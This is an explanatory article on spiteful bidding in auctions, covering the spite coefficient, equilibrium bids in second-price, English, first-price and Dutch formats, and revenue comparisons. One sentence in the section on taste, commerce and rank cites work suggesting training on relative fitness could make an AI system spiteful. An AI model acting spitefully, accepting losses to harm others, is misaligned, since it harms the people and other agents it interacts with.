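# Spiteful Bidding and Relative-Payoff Objectives in Auctions and Markets

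## Auctions, surplus and the utility of a spiteful bidder

A spiteful bidder gains when a rival does badly. Most auction theorists leave this motive out. They assume that a bidder cares only about whether she gets the item and what she pays for it, so if she loses, she doesn't care whether the winner got a bargain or paid far too much. That is probably about right for a stranger at an estate sale, but less obviously so for two telecom companies bidding for the same radio frequencies, because they will compete for the same customers for years afterwards. Without the assumption, several familiar results about auctions fail, including the advice to bid what the item is worth to you when the winner pays the second-highest bid. The same motive appears outside auctions, wherever a firm or its manager wants to beat competitors and not simply to earn as much as possible.

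### Four formats and one example

Theorists mostly study four ways of selling a single item, all described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020). In an English auction the price rises until one bidder remains. In a Dutch auction it starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. The other two formats use sealed bids, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays her own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price (or Vickrey) auction.

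A bidder's value is what the item is worth to her. Here we assume values are private, meaning that only the bidder knows her value and she would not revise it if she learned what the others think. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a charity dinner with a celebrity as an example, but calls purely private values an extreme case because most auctioned items have some worth that all bidders share, such as a resale price. Work on spite still mostly assumes private values. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) does so because the effect of spite is easiest to see in this setting and because many laboratory experiments use it.

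Surplus is the winner's value minus the price. A loser who pays nothing has a surplus of zero. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) uses an example in which bidder A values an item at 5 and bidder B values it at 10. Suppose also that neither knows the other's value, and that each thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12.

In the English auction, a selfish A drops out when the price reaches 5. B gets the item for 5 and has a surplus of 5. The item goes to the bidder who values it most, which economists call an efficient allocation.

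The second-price auction ends the same way, and Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) explains why. If B bids less than 10, he doesn't reduce the price he pays, because A's bid sets it, and he may lose an item he could have won at a profit. Bidding more than 10 changes the outcome only when A's bid lies between 10 and his own, and then he pays more than the item is worth to him. Bidding one's value is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do, which makes it a weakly dominant strategy. Bidders don't have to guess what their rivals will do, which Vickrey counted among the method's main advantages.

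In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing by winning. She therefore shades her bid, setting it below her value and accepting a smaller chance of winning in return for a lower price. The best amount to shade depends on what the others do, so no bid is dominant, and the solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no bidder gains by deviating alone, given beliefs about the others' values. Suppose A always bids half her value. If B bids b, he wins whenever A's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b/12, so his expected surplus is (10 − b) × b/6. This is largest at b = 5, half his value. The same calculation works for A, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their values. For N bidders whose values are spread evenly over the same range from zero up, Vickrey showed that each bids (N − 1)/N of her value, so bidders shade less as their number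 grows. A bidder in a Dutch auction faces the same decision when she chooses the price at which to stop the clock if nobody else has. Here B stops it at 5, before it reaches the 2.5 at which A would have stopped it.

B paid 5 in all four formats partly because of the values chosen for the example. If A's value had been 7, B would have paid 7 in the English and second-price auctions and still 5 in the other two. The formats do, however, produce the same price on average. With two values spread evenly from 0 to 12, the lower value, which sets the price in the English and second-price auctions, averages 4. Half the higher value, which is the price in the other two, also averages 4. This is an example of revenue equivalence, which means that the standard formats earn the seller the same on average when bidders are selfish, risk-neutral and symmetric, with independent private values. Individual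 prices still vary more in some formats than in others. By Vickrey's formula, the variance of the price in this example is four times as large in the English auction as in the Dutch. Vickrey also found that revenue equivalence depends on symmetry. When bidders draw their values from different ranges, the Dutch auction can give the item to the bidder who values it less, and either format can have the higher average price.

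### The spite coefficient

Morgan and colleagues give up the condition that bidders are selfish, and they do it with a single number, the spite coefficient α. A bidder with value v who wins at price p has utility v − p, as before. If she loses to a rival with value w, who pays p, her utility is

−α × (w − p).

The bidder cares only about her own surplus when α = 0, but when α = 1 she dislikes a unit of the winner's surplus as much as she would value a unit of her own, so she cares only about the difference between the two.

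Suppose A and B, each with α = 0.1, bid in a second-price auction. If both bid their values, 5 for A and 10 for B, then B wins, pays 5 and has a surplus of 5, which gives A a utility of −0.5. If A bids 8 instead, B still wins but pays 8, and A's utility rises to −0.2. Sharma and Sandholm use this case to show that truthful bidding is no longer dominant. Overbidding is risky, however, because A does not know B's value. If it had been 7, A's bid of 8 would have won her the item at a price of 7, a loss of 2, while truthful bidding would have given her a utility of −0.2. The equilibrium bid, derived in a later section, balances the gain from raising B's price against the risk of winning at a loss.

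When a winner overpays, w − p is negative and the spiteful loser is pleased. But the formula affects only how people bid. Morgan and colleagues leave the money payoffs unchanged, and an allocation is still efficient when the bidder with the highest value gets the item, even if the loser is unhappy. *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (2012) distinguishes between a bidder's direct payoff and the utility she perceives after taking the others into account. It applies the weights only to direct payoffs, so the pleasure a rival takes in spite does not count in her own utility. It also lets the weight differ between pairs of bidders, so someone can be hostile to one rival and friendly to another.

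Unfortunately the literature has no common scale. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, have each bidder maximise a weighted average of her own profit and her competitors' losses. Waniek, Niescieruk and colleagues (2015), in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, write this out for two players. With a for the weight, it is

(1 − a) × own profit − a × rival's profit.

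Dividing by 1 − a rescales the utility without changing any choice, and leaves own profit minus a/(1 − a) times the rival's profit. So α = a/(1 − a), or equivalently a = α/(1 + α). For example, a = 1/4 corresponds to α = 1/3, and a = 1/2 to α = 1. Above that point, a bidder would give up a unit of her own money to cost her rival less than a unit. At a = 1, where α is infinite, she no longer cares about her own profit, and Waniek and colleagues call her malicious. Sharma and Sandholm allow α only up to 1, which excludes values of a above 1/2. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) puts the weight on the bidder's own surplus, so in that paper a coefficient near zero marks the most spiteful bidder. The same coefficient, such as 0.5, can therefore describe different levels of spite in different papers.

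With several rivals, *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) subtracts the sum of their payoffs. In a one-item auction where losers pay nothing, this is the same as subtracting the winner's surplus, since everyone else's payoff is zero. The two differ when losers also pay. In the dollar auction that Waniek and colleagues study, both bidders pay their bids whoever wins, so a spiteful winner also gains utility from the loser's payment.

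### Taste, commerce and rank

Preferences are negatively interdependent when one agent's utility falls as another's payoff rises. The α formula is about the simplest case, and bidders can come to have this kind of utility for quite different reasons.

One possible source of spite is taste. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness* (1998), the economist David Levine makes a player's utility a linear function of her own money and her opponent's, fixes the weight on her own at 1, and asks what the other weight should be. Experiments on contributions to public goods suggest that it is positive, which is altruism. But Morgan and colleagues cite ultimatum games as evidence of spite. In these games, one player proposes a split of some money, and the other often refuses an unequal split even though refusing leaves both with nothing. So if spite is a taste, it seems to vary with the situation, and a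 value of α measured in one situation should not be expected to hold in all others.

A bidder can have a commercial reason to be spiteful, without any ill feeling. Brandt and colleagues observe that in a closed market, a competitor's loss today is likely to mean gains for oneself later. Ralph Cassady, who surveyed auctions around the world in the 1960s, advised buyers to stay out of the emotional atmosphere of the saleroom, but allowed that a buyer might bid on a lot just to make a competitor pay more, in a passage quoted by Morgan and colleagues. Such a bidder is selfish in the ordinary sense, but over a longer period than one auction. Her α measures how much a unit of the rival's surplus will cost her later, so it should be zero for a rival who sells in another country.

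Some bidders are rewarded by rank. Sharma and Sandholm mention the Trading Agent Competition, a contest between automated traders, where entrants may care more about their rank than their profit. With two contestants, the lead is one profit minus the other, so maximizing it corresponds to α = 1. This only approximates a contest for first place, because the prize depends on who is ahead and not on how far, and a contestant who is well behind may prefer a risky gamble to a better average result. Selection can have a similar effect without a prize. Morgan and colleagues compare their bidders to animals competing for food or mates, and *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* names selection on relative fitness as one way training might make an AI system spiteful.

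"Relative-payoff objective" means any goal that rewards doing better than rivals, whatever the motive behind it. Two bidders with the same α will bid the same in a given auction, so an observer cannot infer the motive from a bid alone. Bidders with different motives begin to bid differently when circumstances change, for instance when the rival leaves the industry or the organiser starts paying for profit instead of rank.

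### Harm at a cost and harm for free

A bidder with a positive α will accept a loss to reduce a rival's surplus. Suppose A can either buy the item for 5.4 or let B have it at that price. Winning costs her 0.4. Losing leaves B with a surplus of 4.6, which at α = 0.1 gives A a utility of −0.46, so she prefers to overpay and win. The biologist W. D. Hamilton called an action spiteful if it harms others without benefiting the actor, and "strongly spiteful" if it harms the actor as well. Morgan and colleagues classify their bidders as strongly spiteful, though the label fits a bidder with a taste for harming rivals better than a company that expects to recover the money later.

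In *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) study a milder form of spite. Their bidder has lexicographic preferences: she ranks outcomes by her own payoff first and considers her rivals' payoffs only to break ties, so she never gives up any of her own payoff to hurt them. They call a set of bids a spite-free Nash equilibrium if no bidder, by changing only her own bid, can raise her own payoff, or keep it the same while lowering at least one rival's payoff and raising none.

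How much this bidder harms her rival depends on what she knows about his bid. If A is sure that B has bid 10 in a second-price auction, she can raise her own bid to just under 10 at no risk and eliminate nearly all of his surplus. If she has no idea what B has bid, any bid above 5 might win at a loss, so she stays at 5. If A instead had α = 0.1, she would bid above 5 in both cases. The lexicographic form can still matter because some auctions tell bidders, before the bidding ends, that certain bids can no longer win but can still raise what others pay.

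### Fixed losses and financial externalities

Economists have two other models in which a loser cares about the outcome, and it is easy to confuse them with spite.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models buyers who suffer a fixed loss if someone else gets the item. The loss depends on who gets it, but not on the price paid. The paper's opening example is the arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union, including 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons but badly wanted to keep them from certain other buyers. A more everyday example is a patent that cuts production costs. If one firm buys it, each competitor loses the difference between its profit before the sale and its profit after.

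A seller can exploit such fears. Say two firms each value a patent at 5, and each would lose 8 if the other got it. Under the selling procedure that Jehiel and colleagues construct, if a firm refuses to take part, the patent goes to its rival. Each firm will therefore pay almost 8 to prevent that, and the seller collects nearly 16 without selling the patent. Selling it to one of them would bring in only about 13. Jehiel and colleagues see a similar pattern in Ukraine, which began to dismantle its arsenal instead of selling it and received large sums from both the United States and Russia as encouragement.

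Maasland and Onderstal (2003), in *Auctions with Financial Externalities*, make the opposite choice and assume that the loser cares only about the price. If the winner pays p, each loser gets φ × p, where φ is a small positive number. Sometimes losers receive this money directly, as when heirs auction an estate among themselves and the losers divide the proceeds. In other cases the benefit is indirect, because a winner who has overspent may become a takeover target, run short of money for the next auction, or cut its investment. Maasland and Onderstal mention the Dutch company KPN, whose shares fell by about 95%, partly because of what it had paid for mobile licences in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands.

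A spiteful loser also gains α for each unit added to the price, but she starts from a loss because the winner's value enters her utility with a minus sign. The loser in Maasland and Onderstal's model, by contrast, benefits from losing at any positive price. Spite therefore raises first-price bids, whereas a larger φ lowers them by making losing more attractive. In second-price auctions the effect of φ is ambiguous, because a bidder is more willing to lose but also wants to raise the price the winner pays.

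The table applies each motive to the example, where A values the item at 5 and B values it at 10. The third column shows the highest price at which A would rather buy the item than let B buy it at the same price.

| A's motive | A's utility if B wins at price p | Highest price A would pay to win | Does A gain if B pays more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 5 | No |
| Spite, α = 0.1 | −0.1 × (10 − p) | 5.45 | Yes |
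| Fixed loss of 2 if B wins | −2 | 7 | No |
| Financial externality, φ = 0.1 | 0.1 × p | 4.55 | Yes |

Only the spiteful bidder both pays above her value to keep B from winning and gains from a higher price when he does win. A company that loses a licence to a competitor may not fit any single row. The licence will strengthen the competitor, and so will any money the competitor saved in buying it, but the two need not hurt the loser at the same rate. The α formula assumes that they do, which seems reasonable for a bidder who has a taste for spite or is ranked by profit, but is a simplification when the motive is commercial.

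## Second-price and English auctions: raising the price a rival pays

A spiteful bidder in a second-price auction can raise the price a winning rival pays by bidding above her own value, but she may then win at a loss. How much she should overbid depends on how likely each outcome is.

### What a slightly higher bid gains and costs

Take A and B again, with α = 0.1, and suppose for now that B bids his value. A believes that value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. Her own value is 5, and she is considering a bid of 5.5.

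There is a 54% chance that B's value is above 5.5. In that case he wins whichever bid A makes, but the higher bid makes him pay 0.5 more, which is worth 0.05 to A. Her expected gain from this case is about 0.027.

There is also a 4% chance that B's value lies between 5 and 5.5. A then wins an item she would otherwise have lost and pays B's bid, which averages 5.25. She loses 0.25 on average, so the expected cost is about 0.010. B misses out on a surplus that would also have averaged 0.25, but at α = 0.1 this adds only 0.001 to A's expected utility.

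If B's value is below 5, A wins at the same price with either bid. Altogether, the higher bid raises her expected utility by about 0.018.

Raising A's bid to 6 would nearly double the gain from B's higher price, but it would quadruple the cost of winning at a loss, because A would win at a loss more often and lose more when she did. Overall, a bid of 6 would improve on a bid of 5 by only 0.0125. Her best bid is about 5.64. Even a very small α leads to some overbidding, because for a tiny increase in the bid, the gain is proportional to the increase and the cost to its square. The gain is therefore larger as long as B might have a higher value than A.

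Morgan and colleagues work out the case of α = 1, with values uniform between 0 and 1. Against a truthful rival, the best bid is halfway between a bidder's value and 1. If A and B both bid truthfully, each has an expected surplus of 1/6. If A switches to the best bid, her expected surplus falls by 1/24, to 1/8, and B's falls by three times as much, to 1/24. She then leads by 1/12 on average.

### The equilibrium bid

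B has the same reasons to overbid, so his truthful bid cannot be part of an equilibrium. Morgan and colleagues look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which both bidders use the same increasing function b(v) to turn a value into a bid. Values run from 0 to 1, and F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is below v, with density f(v).

Suppose A has value v and raises her bid by a small amount ε above b(v). As before, three things change:

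- If B's value is above v, which has probability 1 − F(v), he pays ε more. A gains αε(1 − F(v)).
- If B's value is only just above v, A now overtakes him. This has probability εf(v)/b′(v), where b′(v) is the slope of the bid function. She wins at a price of about b(v) and gets v − b(v).
- In that same case B, whose value is also about v, no longer gets a surplus of v − b(v). This changes A's utility by α(v − b(v)).

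In equilibrium, these effects must add up to zero. Dividing by ε gives the first-order condition

α(1 − F(v)) + (1 + α)(v − b(v)) × f(v)/b′(v) = 0.

The first term is positive for anyone below the top of the range, so the second must be negative, which means b(v) is greater than v. When B bid truthfully, A deprived him of a small gain by outbidding him, but now that he overbids too, outbidding him saves him from a loss she would rather he suffered. This is one reason the equilibrium bid is lower than A's best reply to a truthful rival.

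To solve the condition, write m for (1 + α)/α. Rearranging gives

b′(v)(1 − F(v)) = m × f(v)(b(v) − v).

If we multiply both sides by (1 − F(v))^(m − 1), we can integrate from v up to 1. The bid has to remain finite at the top of the range, which fixes the constant of integration. The result is

b(v) = v + [∫ from v to 1 of (1 − F(t))^m dt] / (1 − F(v))^m.

A first-order condition shows only that small changes do not help, so Morgan and colleagues also check large ones. They let a bidder with value v bid as though her value were x, and find that her expected utility rises with x when x is below v and falls when x is above v, so no other bid does better than the one for v.

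*Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* offers a helpful reading of the formula. The bid equals the expected lowest of m values drawn at random from those above the bidder's own. At α = 1 there are two draws, at α = 0.5 three, and at α = 0.1 eleven. With more draws, the lowest is likely to be closer to v, so less spiteful bidders bid closer to their values. (When m is not a whole number, the formula still applies but the reading is only an analogy.)

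For uniform values, the formula becomes

b(v) = [(1 + α)v + α]/(1 + 2α),

which is the same as v + (1 − v) × α/(1 + 2α). Each bidder therefore goes a fixed fraction of the way from her value to the highest possible value. The fraction is 1/12 at α = 0.1 and 1/3 at α = 1, and it never reaches 1/2, however spiteful the bidders are. The table gives the bids when values run from 0 to 12, as in the example.

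| Value | Bid at α = 0 | Bid at α = 0.5 | Bid at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.50 | 5.33 |
| 5 (A) | 5 | 6.75 | 7.33 |
| 8 | 8 | 9.00 | 9.33 |
| 10 (B) | 10 | 10.50 | 10.67 |
| 12 | 12 | 12.00 | 12.00 |

At α = 0.1, A bids 5.58 and B bids 10.17, so B wins and pays 5.58 instead of 5. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, because everyone uses the same increasing function of value to set their bid.

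The winner can lose money, however. If the two values had been 5 and 6 and α had been 1, the bids would have been 7.33 and 8, and the winner would have paid 7.33 for an item she valued at 6. When values are uniformly distributed, the highest value is equally likely to fall anywhere between the second-highest value and the maximum possible value. The second-highest bidder bids above her value by a fraction α/(1 + 2α) of that range, so the winner overpays in a third of auctions at α = 1, a quarter at α = 0.5, and one in twelve at α = 0.1. Morgan and colleagues describe such bidding as a "frenzy" in which nobody is irrational. Each bidder accepts the risk of an occasional loss because she expects to raise her rival's price more often.

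### Low values, high values and the number of bidders

In the table, overbidding is greatest at the lowest values and disappears at the highest, 12. A bidder with a low value probably faces a rival with a higher one, so she can push up the price with little risk of winning. A bidder with a value of 12 knows she has no higher-value rival whose price she could raise, so she has the same incentives as a selfish bidder and bids her value.

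Overbidding falls as value rises when values are uniformly distributed. Morgan and colleagues state this as a general result, but their formula allows exceptions. Suppose nine values in ten are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest evenly between 1 and 10. At α = 1, a bidder with a value of 0 bids 0.40, while a bidder with a value of 1 bids 4. The second bidder will seldom meet a rival with a higher value, but when she does, his value is probably much higher, so she can raise his price a long way before she risks winning. A bidder with the highest possible value, 10, still bids truthfully.

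Adding bidders does not change the equilibrium bid. Brandt and colleagues, who derived the equilibrium separately, call this surprising. Suppose A has four rivals. If two or more of them bid above her, a slightly higher bid from her changes nothing, because one of the others sets the price. Her higher bid matters only if at least three of the four bid below her, and then she is in effect in a two-bidder auction with the remaining one. More rivals make this less likely, but they reduce the chance of raising the winner's price and the chance of winning at a loss in the same proportion, so the common factor drops out of the first-order condition.

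The number of bidders still affects how much a bidder loses by making an error. Morgan and colleagues show that if a bidder bids as though her value were slightly different from what it is, her expected loss is roughly proportional to the probability density of the highest rival value at her own value. With five bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1, the same small error costs a bidder with a value of 0.8 about 64 times as much as it costs a bidder with a value of 0.2. So in larger auctions the theory predicts the most overbidding from bidders with low values, who have the least reason to get their bids right. They might well bid something else out of carelessness or habit and lose very little.

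The number of bidders also matters if spite is selective. *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* solves, among other cases, one in which every bidder resents the same number of rivals to the same degree and is indifferent to the rest. With uniform values, the equilibrium bid has the form given above, except that α is multiplied by the share of rivals each bidder resents. If each bidder has one enemy and α = 1 towards him, the effective coefficient is 1 with two bidders, 1/2 with three and 1/4 with five. The lowest-value bidder's bid, as a fraction of the highest possible value, falls from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/6. A company that resents only one of its many rivals should therefore overbid less than a company that faces that rival alone.

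### The English auction

In Morgan and colleagues' model of the English auction, the price rises continuously and each bidder holds down a button while she is still willing to buy. A bidder who lets go cannot come back, and everyone can see how many bidders remain.

When two bidders remain, the first to drop out sets the price the other pays, just as the lower bid does in a sealed second-price auction. As the clock rises, A learns that B's value is not very low, because otherwise he would have dropped out. But this rules out only cases in which a small change in her planned drop-out price would have made no difference. The remaining cases keep the same relative probabilities, so she drops out at the price that her sealed bid would have been. If the clock has already passed that price, she drops out at once.

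While three or more bidders remain, a bidder who drops out doesn't set the price, because at least two others keep competing. She therefore lacks the usual reason to overbid, and in the equilibrium that Morgan and colleagues describe, each bidder at this stage leaves when the price reaches her value.

Suppose a third bidder, C, with a value of 3, joins A and B, and all three have α = 0.5. C drops out at 3. A stays in past her value of 5 and drops out at 6.75, and B wins at that price.

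Although C also wants B to pay more, he does better by leaving early, so that A, who can bid more aggressively, competes with B. If C waited until A had gone, A would believe that she was still one of three active bidders when the price reached 5, and she would leave there. C would then have to push up B's price himself. He would do this only as far as 5.25, his own sealed bid, because beyond that the risk of winning is too great for someone with his value. B would pay 5.25 instead of 6.75.

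In a sealed second-price auction the same three people would bid 5.25, 6.75 and 10.50, and B would again pay 6.75. C bids differently in the two formats, but this does not affect the price. In both, the bidder with the second-highest value sets the price using the same function, so the price is the same in every individual auction, and so is the expected revenue. Both formats earn more than the first-price and Dutch auctions, as the next section explains. The number of bidders affects how much of the spite an observer can see. In an English auction with ten bidders, eight leave at their true values and only the last two go beyond them.

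This last prediction is less secure than the one about the price. In a footnote, Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that the English auction has a continuum of symmetric equilibria. While three or more bidders remain, they can drop out according to essentially any increasing function of their values, provided that nobody stays beyond the price at which she would leave if only two were left. They might all leave well below their values, or they might stay up to their sealed second-price bids, in which case the difference between the formats disappears. Truthful early exits are the most natural choice, but they don't follow from spite alone. The final price is the same in all these equilibria because the last two bidders behave the same way.

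### When bidders know each other's values

The price depends heavily on A's uncertainty about B. Sharma and Sandholm consider the case where A and B know each other's values, again 5 and 10 with α = 0.1. B would rather win than let A have the item at any price up to about 9.5. A can therefore stay in an English auction until just below that price without any risk of winning, and B pays about 9.5, compared with 5.58 when values are private.

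Brandt and colleagues, however, find that revealing the bidders' values reduces revenue in sealed second-price auctions. The two results need not conflict, because whether disclosure helps the seller depends on which equilibrium the bidders settle on. With known values, a sealed auction between A and B can have an equilibrium at any price between about 5.5 and 9.5. For example, if A expects B to bid no more than 6, she will bid just under 6, and neither can then gain by bidding differently. In the English auction, A can find out how high B will bid by staying in.

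### Other forms of spite

The α formula is only one way to describe a bidder who dislikes a rival's gains, so Morgan and colleagues ask whether overbidding depends on it. They consider two bidders whose utility can be any smooth function of their own expected surplus and their rival's. Starting from the selfish equilibrium, they add a slight dislike of the rival's surplus. In a second-price auction, a higher bid from A reduces B's expected surplus because B pays more when he wins. At the selfish equilibrium, a small change in A's bid has no first-order effect on her own surplus, so even a slight dislike of B's surplus leads her to bid more. The same reasoning applies to the last two bidders in an English auction.

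They call this argument heuristic. It gives the direction of the first small change, but not the size of the overbid or the effect of strong spite. They also find that overbidding persists if a bidder cares about the surplus of one representative rival rather than the winner's in particular.

The argument does require that the rival's surplus is what bothers her. In Maasland and Onderstal's model, where each loser gains φ for every unit the winner pays, the equilibrium bid for values uniform between 0 and 1 is

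b(v) = φ/[(1 + φ)(1 + 2φ)] + v/(1 + 2φ).

This bid also rises more slowly than value and, with private values, does not depend on the number of bidders. But a bidder with the highest possible value, scaled to 1, bids only 1/(1 + φ). With φ = 0.1 and values from 0 to 12, bidders overbid only if their values are below about 5.45. A bids 5.08 and B bids 9.24. B bids below value because B has little chance of raising anyone's price, and losing to someone who pays a high price is an attractive alternative to winning. Overbidding by low-value bidders would therefore fit either model, while bids below value from the highest-value bidders would count against spite.

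Spite also raises bids when the winner pays the third-highest bid. In *The spite motive in third price auctions*, Mill (2017) shows that spiteful bidders in this format bid more in the symmetric equilibrium than selfish, risk-neutral ones, which agrees with earlier experiments. Mill also finds that spiteful bidders bid exactly as people would if they expected to regret their decisions, so a researcher who sees only the bids in a third-price auction cannot tell the two motives apart.

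Morgan and colleagues use symmetry at several steps of their analysis, and they name the assumption that all bidders are equally spiteful as a key limitation. They suspect that bidders would still overbid if some were more spiteful than others, and Sharma and Sandholm later solved that case for two bidders. With unequal spite, however, the allocation may be inefficient, because a very spiteful bidder could outbid someone who values the item more.

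They also admit that their assumption of independent private values is not justified in many auctions. If the item has a resale value that all bidders share, A can learn about it from how long B stays in, and she has to allow for the possibility that she wins only because she has overestimated it. The first-order condition above leaves out both effects, so the bids in the table should not be applied to such auctions.

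## First-price and Dutch auctions, and which format earns more

In a first-price auction the winner pays his own bid, so a loser cannot raise the winner's price. A spiteful bidder can hurt her rival only by winning the item, which deprives him of the surplus he would have gained from winning it.

Suppose again that A has a value of 5 and α = 0.1, and that B is selfish and bids half his value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If A were selfish too, she would bid 2.5. Bidding 2.6 instead lowers her own expected surplus by about 0.002, but she also beats B when his value is between 5 and 5.2. This happens one time in 60 and costs him 2.55 on average, so his expected loss is about 0.043, which is worth 0.004 to A. That exceeds the 0.002 she gives up, so she prefers 2.6 to 2.5. Her best bid is about 2.63.

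The same α raises A's best bid by only 0.13 here, compared with 0.64 in the second-price auction. A higher bid by A in a second-price auction costs B money whenever B wins and A's bid is the second-highest, even if their values are far apart, while in a first-price auction it affects B only if it makes A outbid him.

### The equilibrium bid

Suppose both bidders use the same increasing function b(v), and A, whose value is v, raises her bid from b(v) by a small amount ε.

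- If B's value is below v, which has probability F(v), she would have won anyway and now pays ε more. She loses εF(v).
- If B's value is only just above v, which has probability εf(v)/b′(v), she now wins and gains v − b(v).
- In that same case B misses a surplus of about v − b(v), which is worth α(v − b(v)) to her.

In equilibrium the gains equal the loss, so

b′(v)F(v) = (1 + α) × f(v)(v − b(v)).

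With n bidders, A might overtake any of n − 1 rivals, which multiplies the right-hand side by n − 1. Write k for (n − 1)(1 + α). If we multiply both sides by F(v)^(k − 1) and integrate up from the lowest value, we get the equilibrium that Morgan and colleagues derive:

b(v) = v − [∫ from 0 to v of F(t)^k dt] / F(v)^k.

For uniform values this becomes

b(v) = v × [1 − 1/(n + α(n − 1))].

A selfish bidder has k = n − 1, so spite has the same effect on bids as multiplying the number of rivals by 1 + α. At α = 1, two spiteful bidders each bid two-thirds of their values, as selfish bidders would in an auction with three. *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* extends this to bidders who each resent only d of their rivals, which makes k = n − 1 + αd. At α = 1, each resented rival therefore has the same effect on bids as one extra rival. With five bidders, each bids 4/5 of her value if all are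 selfish, 5/6 if each resents one rival, and 8/9 if each resents all four.

As α grows, so does k, and the bid approaches the bidder's value. Brandt and colleagues describe first-price bidders as "more truthful" the more spiteful they are. With two bidders, the bid is 52% of value at α = 0.1, 67% at α = 1 and 92% at α = 10. The bid never exceeds the bidder's value, because a rival who pays what the item is worth to him has no surplus left to destroy. The winner therefore never loses money in this equilibrium, whereas in the second-price auction a third of winners pay more than their value at α = 1.

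The formats also differ in who overbids most. In a first-price auction with uniform values, a bidder's overbid is proportional to her value, so the highest-value bidders overbid most. At α = 1, A overbids by 0.83 and B by 1.67. In the second-price auction, the lowest-value bidders overbid most. Morgan and colleagues expect a simple love of winning, by contrast, to raise bids by the same amount at every value.

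As with selfish bidders, a Dutch auction leads to the same bids as a sealed first-price auction.

Aradhye and colleagues study a milder spite, which matters only when a bidder is choosing between options that give her the same expected surplus. It would leave bids at their selfish level, because any other bid would lower her own expected surplus.

### The same bids from risk aversion

An older explanation for high bids in first-price auctions is that bidders dislike risk. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, describe a higher bid as a kind of insurance. The bidder accepts a smaller gain from winning in exchange for a lower chance of ending up with nothing.

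A common way to model this is to say that a surplus of t gives a bidder utility t^ρ. At ρ = 1 she is risk-neutral, and lower values of ρ make her more risk-averse. Suppose she is selfish, her value is v, and she bids as though it were x. She wins with probability F(x)^(n − 1), so her expected utility is

(v − b(x))^ρ × F(x)^(n − 1).

Maximizing this is the same as maximizing its logarithm, ρ ln(v − b(x)) + (n − 1) ln F(x). In equilibrium the maximum must be at x = v, which requires

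b′(v)F(v) = [(n − 1)/ρ] × f(v)(v − b(v)).

This is the spiteful bidder's condition with 1/ρ in place of 1 + α, so the two equilibria are identical when ρ = 1/(1 + α), for any number of bidders and any distribution of values. Morgan and colleagues proved this and conclude that first-price auctions alone can never separate the two models. They mention an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which bids in two-bidder auctions rose by 0.667 for each unit of value, as both α = 1 and ρ = 1/2 predict.

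Outside the laboratory, economists usually don't know the bidders' values either. With two bidders and values from 0 to 12, a bid of 6 could come from a selfish, risk-neutral bidder with a value of 12, or a bidder with a value of 9 and either α = 1 or ρ = 1/2. Pease and Whitmeyer note that researchers typically can't separate values from preferences using bids alone, and need other variation, such as a change of format. An economist who wrongly assumed selfish, risk-neutral bidding here would overestimate values by a third, and Morgan and colleagues warn that this kind of error would carry over into advice on reserve prices.

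Profits can also give a false impression of spite. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, consider two bidders with uniform values, one of whom bids half her value, as a selfish, risk-neutral bidder would in equilibrium. If the other bids more than half but less than about 73% of his value, he earns more than she does, though both earn less than if he had also bid half. For example, with values from 0 to 12, if he bids two-thirds of his value, he earns 1.63 on average and she earns 1.50, instead of 2 each. He may bid this much only because he is afraid of losing, even though he appears to be sacrificing profit to get ahead of her.

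Second-price auctions can help distinguish spite from risk aversion. When a selfish bidder knows her own value, bidding that value is a dominant strategy however risk-averse she is, so risk aversion cannot explain a bid above it. Pease and Whitmeyer show that risk aversion lowers her bid if she learns the item's value only after winning. *Spite vs. risk* reports an experiment with another format that can separate the two motives, a second-price auction in which losers also pay.

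### Revenue

The table shows the average price for two equally spiteful bidders with values uniform between 0 and 12.

| α | First-price and Dutch | Second-price and English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.19 | 4.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 4.80 | 6.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 5.33 | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 7.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 7.33 | 7.81 | 0.48 |
| Infinite | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0 |

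At α = 1, the price is 5/9 of the highest possible value in the second-price auction and 4/9 in the first-price auction, compared with 1/3 when bidders are selfish.

The bidder with the higher value wins in every row, and his value averages 8. The rows differ in how the seller and the winner divide that 8. When bidders are selfish, the winner keeps 4 on average, while at α = 1 he keeps 2.67 in the first-price auction and 1.33 in the second-price auction. Equal spite therefore moves money from the bidders to the seller without reducing the total. When one bidder is more spiteful than the other, the item can go to the bidder with the lower value, and which format earns more can also reverse.

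For n bidders with uniform values, the difference in revenue, as a share of the highest possible value, is

α / {[n(1 + α) − α](1 + 2α)}.

Morgan and colleagues correctly state that this difference decreases in n. At α = 1, it falls from 1/9 with two bidders to 1/27 with five. Contrary to their description, it does not decrease in α throughout, because it is zero at α = 0 and positive above that. It rises until α = √(n/(2(n − 1))), which is 1 for two bidders and about 0.79 for five, and then falls.

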